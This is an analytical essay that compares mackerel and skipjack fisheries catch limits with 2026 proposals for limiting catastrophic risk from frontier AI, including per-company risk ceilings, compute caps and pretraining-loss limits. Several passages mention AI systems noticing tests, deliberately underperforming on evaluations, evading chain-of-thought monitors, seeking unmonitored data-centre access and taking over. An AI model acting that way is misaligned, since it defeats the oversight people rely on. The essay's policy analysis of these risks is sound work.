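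### Quotas that exceed the total

Suppose the three fleets in the first section's example had no agreed shares and claimed 55%, 40% and 35% of the catch, a total of 130%. With a TAC of 9,100 tonnes, they would take 11,830 tonnes and F would be 0.27 instead of 0.20, although each fleet could say it had kept to its fair share.

ICES calculates that mackerel catches have exceeded its advice by 39% on average since 2010. The excess has varied widely, whereas it would have stayed about the same if each government had applied the same inflated percentage to the advice every year.

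| Year | Advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 857,185 | 1,173,000 | 1,161,226 | 35% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 | 12% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (forecast) | 31% |

The advised catch for 2018 fell by 36%, while the actual catch fell by 12%. The next year the advised catch rose by 40% and the actual catch fell again, which nearly closed the gap between them. Governments seem to adjust their quotas towards the advice slowly, so catches exceed the advice most just after a steep cut, when scientists are most worried about the stock.

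A growing stock had made it easy to avoid the question of shares. Between 2003 and 2014 the spawning stock grew from 2.4 to 12.9 million tonnes, and mackerel spread north and west. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 159,263 in 2011, and the Faroese catch from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The older fishing nations did not have to cut their catches to make room for them, and the British and Norwegian catches rose too.

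By 2024 the stock had shrunk by three-quarters, and the total catch was 36% below its 2014 level. Norway's catch fell by 10% and the UK's by 22%, while Iceland's and the Faroe Islands' roughly halved, so Norway's share of the total rose from 20% to 28%. Countries with a long history in the fishery tend to base their claims on past catches, and newer ones on the amount of mackerel in their waters. A decline in the stock can therefore change the strength of each claim as well as the amount to be divided.

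A government that cuts its catch alone also gets little in return. In the ICES forecasts, each tonne left in the sea in 2026 adds about 0.83 tonnes to the spawning stock of 2027. If a country that takes a tenth of the catch left 10,000 tonnes uncaught, it would give up all of that fish itself, but other countries would take most of any later catch made possible by the extra 8,300 tonnes of spawning stock.

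It is harder to show that the excess catches caused the decline. On ICES's current figures, F stayed below 0.191 every year from 2010 to 2021, although catches always exceeded the advice. F rose above 0.191 in 2022 and reached 0.27 in 2024. The number of two-year-old fish joining the stock fell from about 26 billion a year in 2012 and 2013 to about 3 billion in 2023 and 2024. Poor breeding probably explains most of the decline up to 2021, and heavy fishing made it worse after that.

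Those figures come from a 2025 overhaul of the assessment that raised the estimated stock and lowered estimated fishing mortality. FiskerForum, a fishing news site, reports that the Icelandic MP and biologist Sigurjón Thórðarson took the revision to mean that the stock had been much larger than anyone had believed. Two Norwegian government scientists, Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, replied in FiskerForum that the absolute size of the stock has little effect on the advice. If the estimate of the stock doubles, the same past catches imply a lower rate of fishing, and the rate that scientists consider sustainable falls with it. They are right about the advice, but such a revision still gives a government a reason to doubt the next cut.

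### Why the advice doubled

On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (Havforskningsinstituttet, 2026), a notice from Norway's Institute of Marine Research, gives the new estimate of the spawning stock as 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit. The condition for stocks below the limit therefore no longer applied.

The advice for 2026 can be used to split the increase into two steps, if the reference points have stayed the same.

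| Step | Catch (tonnes) | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for 2026 | 174,357 | |
| Same stock, without the condition for stocks below the limit | 299,010 | 70% |
| New estimate of the stock (the advice for 2027) | 352,938 | 30% |

About 125,000 of the extra 179,000 tonnes came from crossing the reference point, and about 54,000 from a larger stock estimate. The split depends slightly on which change is applied first, but crossing the reference point accounts for most of the increase.

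The estimate was larger mostly because of new information about fish already in the sea. With a catch of 400,000 tonnes in 2026, the previous year's forecast implied a spawning stock of about 2.71 million tonnes, so the new estimate is some 18% higher. Salthaug attributes the higher estimate to the cut in catches and a fair number of two-year-olds entering the stock. The forecasts suggest that the cut has contributed little so far, because repeating the 2025 catch would have lowered the 2026 spawning stock by only about 70,000 tonnes. The remaining difference of nearly half a million tonnes must come from more young fish than ICES had assumed, a revised count of older fish, or both, but the biomass totals do not show how much each contributed.

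At 2.71 million tonnes the stock would still have been below the limit. An 18% change in the estimate doubled the advised catch because it moved the estimate above the limit. ICES's 95% range for the 2025 stock ran from 2.0 to 3.8 million tonnes, with the limit well inside it. Havforskningsinstituttet estimates a 33% risk that the stock will be below the limit again in 2028, even if the fleets follow the new advice.

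The southern bluefin rule limits how much the total can change, which would have reduced both the fall and the rise. ICES's default method has no such limits. Such limits would normally be part of a long-term management strategy, which the mackerel states have not all agreed on. Because the states have not settled the shares, the total can change by 70% one year and 102% the next, which in turn makes the shares harder to settle.

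### A doubling and an 11% cut

*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) and *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), published a day later, are both correct. The first compared the new advice with the previous year's advice. The second reported an 11% cut because it compared the new advice with the amount that fleets were expected to catch in 2026.

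| Compared with | Tonnes | Advice of 352,938 tonnes is |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for 2026 | 174,357 | 102% higher |
| Expected catch in 2026 | just under 400,000 | 11% lower |
| Advice for 2025 | 576,958 | 39% lower |
| Forecast catch in 2025 | 755,143 | 53% lower |

Each side used the comparison that suited it. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improving stock vindicated the governments that had set a higher total for 2026. The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, told all mackerel countries to make the 11% cut. If governments had agreed shares, both comparisons would lead to the same quotas. Without agreed shares, a negotiator can treat the 352,938 tonnes as a gain to claim part of or as a loss for others to absorb.

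Gatt's argument fits poorly with the forecasts. Catching 400,000 tonnes in 2026 instead of the advised 174,357 would lower that year's spawning stock by only about 1%, so the 2026 estimate cannot show whether the higher total was safe. The forecast reduction would grow to about 6% in 2027.

### Agreements among some of the states

After ICES called for 174,357 tonnes, the EU asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in international waters, to set limits in line with the advice. Most members refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed on their own 2026 total of 299,010 tonnes, 48% below the 2025 advice. ICES would have advised the same figure without the condition for stocks below the limit.

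The deal was an advance, since it included a new sharing arrangement and the expected catch fell by almost half. But it left out the EU, Greenland and Russia, and the expected catch of about 400,000 tonnes is still a third above the four countries' total and 2.3 times the advice. In the *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, the four governments said they wanted a long-term strategy in place for setting the 2027 total. They also promised to keep contributing to the mackerel surveys, which are used to determine the total, partly because data on where the fish are would help establish a basis for quota shares.

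In June 2026 the five coastal states other than the EU asked ICES to test control rules with a minimum rate of fishing, so the catch limit would never be zero. ICES agreed to publish the results with the 2027 advice but said they would not change the headline figure, because not all the relevant managers had joined the request. Any party left out of a deal on shares can therefore also delay a better way of setting the total.

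NEAFC adopted mackerel measures the same month. *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (Perishable News, 2026) reports that the EU, the UK and Iceland also decided to apply them in their own waters and to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit. Extending the measures to national waters matters because only 14% of the 2024 catch came from international waters. Russia, the target of the port ban, took about 85,000 tonnes that year, or 9% of the total, and neither step divides the other 91% among the countries that fish it.

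Buyers have also pressed for agreed shares. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that the North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which represents more than 50 retailers, suppliers and food companies, counted over a million tonnes caught above the advice in five years. The ICES figures for 2020 to 2024 give the same result. *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reports that European supermarkets again called for a lasting solution in October 2026. The coastal states still had no comprehensive agreement on shares when the new advice came out at the end of September.

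### Indian Ocean skipjack

The mackerel states lack both an agreed harvest control rule and agreed shares. In 2016 the members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission adopted a harvest control rule for skipjack, a small, fast-growing tuna, without national shares, although they had been discussing how to allocate tuna catches since 2011. If the stock is at or above 40% of its unfished size, the rule sets the catch at a fixed fraction of the stock. Below 40% the fraction falls, reaching zero at 10%.

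The first skipjack limit was 470,029 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020. Fleets caught about 607,000 tonnes in 2018, 29% over the limit, and about 550,000 in each of the next two years. The limit for 2021 to 2023 was 513,572 tonnes, and the 2022 catch was again about 30% over. No member had a quota, so the commission could not hold any of them to account for the excess.

The commission's scientists estimate that the stock still grew, from about 40% of its unfished size in 2016 to 53% in 2022. Under the rule, the limit then rose to 628,606 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026, more than the fleets had caught in 2018. The higher limit reduced the excess catch, although no member had agreed to catch less. If the next assessment lowers the limit, the members will have to divide the cut without an agreed method.

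## Frontier AI: the limits proposed in 2026

The countries that fish for Indian Ocean skipjack have a catch limit for the whole stock, although they have not divided it among themselves. Governments and AI companies have no such limit for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and they do not agree on how much risk would be tolerable or how much the companies are already creating.

### How much risk is tolerable

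Some dangerous industries express acceptable risk as a number. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite two examples in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

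AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI, for example, set its threshold for AI self-improvement at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Such a threshold describes what a model can do, but not the probability or size of the harm, which also depend on who can use the model, how capable attackers are and how well the safeguards work.

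*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none described how it had chosen a tolerance.

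Some companies had specified the severity of harm. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not state an acceptable probability for it. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the company had no equivalent for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind stated that it had set no acceptance criteria for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The scores cover what the companies had written down by late 2025, which may differ from what they do in practice.

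Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the increase over a baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if a company compares each new model only with its predecessor, ten successive increases of half a percentage point look small individually but raise the total risk by five points.

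### How much risk companies are creating

Outsiders have little evidence for estimating the current level of risk. In autumn 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The speed-up matters because AI systems that do most of the research on their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

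The tests are also becoming less useful. In another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### The debate over pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not propose a speed or a limit. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of Anthropic and OpenAI.

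On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace frontier model development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz doubted whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that refusing would show they wanted regulation to protect them from competitors.

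Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, the Chinese developers will pull ahead. This constraint makes a total hard to choose, because the tolerable risk then depends on a rival's actions as well as on how much danger a society would accept.

The same month, Anthropic began to publish figures that a limit might be based on. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

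### A maximum risk per company

The most direct proposal would limit risk itself. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*. One of its four options is a legal ceiling on the existential risk that each company creates, for example less than 1% a month. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

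The US government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and regulators would take a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. The estimates have to look ahead because nobody could correct the limit after a catastrophe. But an average can hide serious disagreement. Estimates of 0.1% and 1.9% average to 1%, as do two estimates of 1%.

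The paper derives the 1% from an illustration. It supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, 40% over 18 months is roughly 1% per company per month. The threshold therefore reflects the level of risk the paper estimates the United States could achieve alone, which may be far higher than its citizens would accept. The paper calls the threshold enormously high and contrasts it with the aviation standard. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times aviation's hourly limit of one in a billion, for a much worse outcome.

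The limit would tighten if China adopted similar rules and loosen if China accelerated. It could therefore loosen just when competition was making development more dangerous.

Every company would get the same allowance, whatever its size, and nothing would restrict the number of companies. If n companies each run a 1% risk every month for t months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

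Total risk = 1 − 0.99^(n × t)

Five companies at the limit for a year make 60 company-months, and 1 − 0.99^60 is 45%.

| Companies at the limit | Total risk over 12 months | Total risk over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 70% | 84% |

All ten companies in the last row would be obeying the law. A limit per company therefore fixes the total only if the government also fixes the number of companies and the length of time. Even with three companies, if the rule slowed development by a year, as its supporters hope, and the companies stayed at the limit for 30 months, the total would reach 60% instead of the intended 40%.

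The independence assumption may be wrong. Companies use similar training methods, so a flaw in one company's models could exist in all of them. In the extreme case, where all five would fail in the same month or not at all, the total risk for a year would be 11%, the same as for a single company. The true figure could be anywhere from 11% to about 45%, depending on how correlated the companies' risks are.

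The authors prefer this option in principle because it gives companies a reason to reduce danger as well as speed. A company could stay within its limit by using a less efficient but safer design, or by monitoring its AI agents more closely. The authors also list serious weaknesses. It depends on having competent assessors, companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company. The event is also hard to define. An early sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off a data centre, is vague, while a clear sign, such as a billion deaths, comes too late for a government to respond.

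### A cap on compute for capabilities research

Compute is easier to measure than risk. In August, a post by the AI Futures Project suggested that companies should spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a more detailed scheme, with a 15% cap on the share spent on research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They expect this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

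Their illustration of a company's accounts shows how large the shift would be, although it stops at 20%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies would measure these shares by logging every job on their chips, converting different chips to a common unit and sorting the jobs into categories. Any work that improves capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish the results every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, and that an outside auditor verify the results.

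Companies could cheat by hiding work on another firm's computers or labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rule. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Stelling and colleagues note that this law limits fines to $1 million per violation, and Dean and Larsen want to move the reports to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, as soon as possible.

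The cap limits every company to the same percentage of its own compute. At 15%, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities research, and one with 200,000 chips could use 30,000. The large company keeps its advantage, and the total research compute allowed across the industry grows with every new data centre. A company that cut its research share from 66% to 15% would regain its original research compute once its total compute reached 4.4 times its starting level.

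Better algorithms also let companies get more from the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks a large part of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient use of compute. A cap would slow the experiments that find such improvements, but would not limit the improvements directly.

The August post suggests that the government could adjust the shares as measured capabilities change. It mentions the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's overall ability. Companies might respond by training models to do badly on the tests, but the authors think auditors could probably detect this. They add that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at lower capability levels, while the danger is greatest later.

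Another option in the same post limits which models companies may use for AI research. If they could use only models at least nine months old, each generation would reach the public before it helped to build its successor. The rule would slow research more when progress was fast, because nine-month-old models would then be further behind the newest ones.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting a measure of the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. Its loss on a test text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.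 This loss is also called log-perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss to a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
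| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects the current monitors to become less reliable as models improve, and models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. Once developers reached the milestone, they would agree on a new limit and milestone.

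The limit would be the same for every developer, so there would be nothing to divide. It would also not restrict how many companies could train models just short of it. OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the idea, but several of the company's researchers stressed that it was not yet a specific proposal. Davidmanheim (2026) records their replies in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

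### Objections to a limit on loss

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published his company's own loss figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them:

- Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well.
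- Developers can change the number by organising training differently or by changing the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures support the first point. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. The gap is larger for OpenAI's models.

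| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pachocki's wording allows for this objection, because the limits would also use other measurements.

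Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the figures fall. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,170, but one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The first has a loss per token of 0.90. The second has a loss of 0.69 and would appear to have reached the range that worries Pachocki. Measuring loss per word would remove this difference, and OpenAI's researchers said the adjustment was easy. The companies would still need a shared test text, and OpenAI measures its own models on private code.

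In a comment on the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise its measured loss without making a model much less useful. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Stein-Perlman also objects to limiting finished models at all, because companies could keep improving their algorithms while they waited and progress would jump when the limit ended. He prefers caps on compute, followed by delays before companies may use new models for their own research. He does not expect researchers to find strong evidence soon that it is safe to continue. Without such evidence, he argues, the milestone would either block development indefinitely or have to be weak.

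Kaplan would instead track measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that there is no reliable science yet of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### How fast loss is falling

The speed of progress determines how much time a limit would leave for reaching the milestone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models tested on the same set of private code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a model with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

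The faster rate may not last. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly when the backlog runs out. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have considered this. Some of the change could also come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI used a small test set and changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

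Capability scores do not show the same break. To explain this, METR hypothesises in a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. A model that predicts text much better may therefore not improve as much on tests that allow long answers. Until researchers settle the question, a regulator who tracked loss would conclude that progress had sped up sharply in 2026, while one who tracked the ECI would see the earlier trend continuing.

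## Applying a harvest control rule to an AI risk total

Each part of a harvest control rule has a rough counterpart in AI, but each comparison fails at some point. Pretraining loss and capability scores imply different rates of AI improvement. Fisheries scientists have the same problem when a survey and a catch rate conflict, but they can also use the weight of fish landed, and frontier AI has no equivalent record.

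| Fisheries | Nearest counterpart for AI | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Stock size | Risk that society could still accept | Nobody can survey it |
| Catch | Risk that each company creates | Nobody can weigh it, only count activities such as computing |
| Index of abundance | Capability scores, incidents, test results for monitors | No past data link them to the chance of catastrophe |
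| Reference point | Tolerable total | Biology does not narrow the choice |
| Uncertainty buffer | Cut in the limit when experts disagree | The spread comes from opinions, not from repeated assessments |
| Quota share | Percentage of the permitted activity | The same activity may be more dangerous at one company than at another |

The biggest problem with applying a harvest control rule to AI risk is that there is no equivalent of a catch record. Scientists used recorded catches to scale the northern cod estimate in tonnes, and auction sales revealed southern bluefin catches missing from logbooks. A year without an AI catastrophe gives little evidence of whether the chance of one was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20.

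Regulators could count compute instead, but less compute for capabilities research does not always mean less risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts. The rate at which people risk losing control of AI is:

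Hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline, halving the share of compute for capabilities research stretches the takeoff from 18 to 22.1 months. Exposure to the monthly danger then lasts 23% longer, but safety researchers have more time to add to S, and the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving compute to it from capabilities research would raise the total risk, whereas a smaller catch in a fishery leaves more fish in the sea.

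Fish stocks also replace what boats take, so regulators can set the same well-chosen TAC every year. But risks of catastrophe accumulate, so an AI risk total needs an end date, and whoever sets the next total has to count the risk the last one allowed.

Choosing the total is a value judgement, so two people who agreed on every fact about AI could still choose different totals. Company policies offer little help. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that one developer's policy named public biology benchmarks as an early test but did not give the score that would cause concern.

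### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an invented example of how the parts could fit together, not a recommendation. Its figures serve only to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. Auditors count the compute that each company spends on capabilities research, in units that set the industry's use in a base year at 100.
2. A legislature chooses the tolerable total, say a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming year.
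3. Each member of an expert panel estimates how many units would create that much risk. The median answer is the unbuffered limit, L, which is 100 units in this example.
4. The American P* formula turns the panel's disagreement into a buffer. Sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the answers, and the legislature chooses P*.
5. Two indicators, o and s, can lower the total further.
6. Each company holds a fixed percentage of the result.

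Total = L × exp(σ × z(P*)) × o × s

The oversight indicator, o, depends on the share of planted acts of sabotage that a company's monitors catch in outside tests. It is one at 95% or more and falls in a straight line to zero at 80%, as in a hockey-stick rule. The speed indicator, s, is the agreed yearly rise in a capability index divided by the actual rise, capped at one. For example, if monitors catch 92% of the sabotage, o is 0.8, and if the index rises by 20 points instead of the agreed 15, s is 0.75.

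| Units of compute | Experts nearly agree (σ = 0.36) | Tenfold disagreement (σ = 2.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbuffered limit | 100 | 100 |
| After the buffer, with P* = 0.05 | 55.3 | 2.3 |
| After the two indicators | 33.2 | 1.4 |
| Company A, 50% | 16.6 | 0.68 |
| Company B, 30% | 10.0 | 0.41 |
| Company C, 20% | 6.6 | 0.27 |

A fourth company would have to obtain part of an existing share, so its entry would not raise the total, whereas it would under the AI Futures Project's ceiling for each company. Somebody would still have to choose the first percentages. Basing them on past compute would reward the companies that had expanded fastest, just as basing shares on catch histories rewarded the heaviest fishers in New Zealand.

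The rule would also need a clause for exceptional circumstances. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies prepare for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model seeking unmonitored access to their data centre. Either event could trigger the clause, as could the discovery of hidden compute. Southern bluefin managers generally leave the TAC in place while scientists judge the evidence. For AI, the safer default would be to halt capabilities research during the review, because the harm could occur before the review ended.

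### What the buffer does

The next table gives the share of the unbuffered limit that remains at different levels of disagreement.

| P* | σ = 0.36 | σ = 1.15 | σ = 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 0.40 | 91% | 75% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 7% | 0.5% |

If sigma is 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, a typical expert's estimate differs from the median by a factor of ten, and the middle two-thirds of the panel's estimates span a factor of 100. If the middle two-thirds span only a factor of ten, sigma is 1.15.

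At a P* of 0.05, raising sigma from 0.36 (the Pacific council's first figure) to 2.30 shrinks the limit 24-fold, even though the median expert's answer stays the same. At the council's P* of 0.45, three-quarters of the limit remains. If experts disagree this much, the legislature's choice of P* therefore determines whether the formula produces a near-ban or a modest cut.

A P* of 0.45 is also riskier than it looks, because experts whose estimates are far above the median raise the average risk much more than the optimists lower it. For small risks, the average is exp(σ × z(P*)) × exp(σ²/2) times the tolerable total. With a σ of 2.30, the average is about ten times the tolerable total at a P* of 0.45 and a third of it at 0.05.

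Published estimates give a rough idea of the actual spread. Gan cites a 75% chance of catastrophe for a full-speed takeoff, a forecasting group's 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and survey medians of 5% to 10%. If all four figures are treated as estimates of the same thing, converting them to cumulative hazards gives a sigma of about 1.4, which leaves 10% of the limit at a P* of 0.05. Part of that spread is not disagreement, because the 75% assumes that a takeoff happens and the others do not.

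The limit also depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose nine experts have a sigma of 0.36 and a tenth joins who thinks the safe limit is 100 times lower. Sigma rises to about 1.5, and at a P* of 0.05 the limit drops from 55 units to 9. Regulators could use a measure of spread that excludes outliers, but that would discard the tenth expert's estimate even if it was right.

Agreement among experts can also be dangerous, because it shrinks the buffer even when they share the same error. If the whole panel overstates the safe limit tenfold, the limit set with a sigma of 2.30 has a 26% chance of being too high, instead of the intended 5%. With a sigma of 0.36, the chance is close to 100%. Repeated fish assessments draw on at least some new data, whereas AI experts may agree because they have read the same papers.

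The formula also assumes that the panel's opinions form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If half the panel puts the safe limit at 1,000 units and half at 10, sigma is again about 2.30 and the formula gives 2.3 units, which is below even the lower estimate. The result hides the choice between two opposed theories because the formula fits one curve to both.

### Overshoot may be irreversible

Fishery managers can correct many of a control rule's mistakes later by lowering the catch limit. Canada overfished northern cod for years and still has a stock to manage, but nobody could lower the limit on AI risk after losing control of AI.

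The best reply is to start with a low limit and raise it only as evidence accumulates. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that can learn about a technology's dangers by using it or by waiting. Using it is risky because society cannot reverse its adoption, and waiting is costly. They prove that an adaptive speed limit is robust to how the firm learns. The whaling procedure similarly allows no catch until surveys indicate that the stock is probably healthy.

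This works only if signs of danger appear before a catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal from building them. That record is weak evidence of safety if the indicators would look good until late, as the trawlers' catch rate for northern cod did. The fisheries method can reduce the chance of a first overshoot, but its main strength is correction over many seasons, which would be of no use after a catastrophic overshoot.

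### No catastrophes to learn from

Fisheries scientists revise their estimates when new catches and surveys come in. Catastrophes are too rare to supply such data, which is one reason GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls a model's absolute risk difficult to quantify.

Analysts can instead split a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for harms such as cyberattacks. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers, and then estimates how much the models add. The approach suits harms that people already cause. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, so estimates of it rely much more on judgement.

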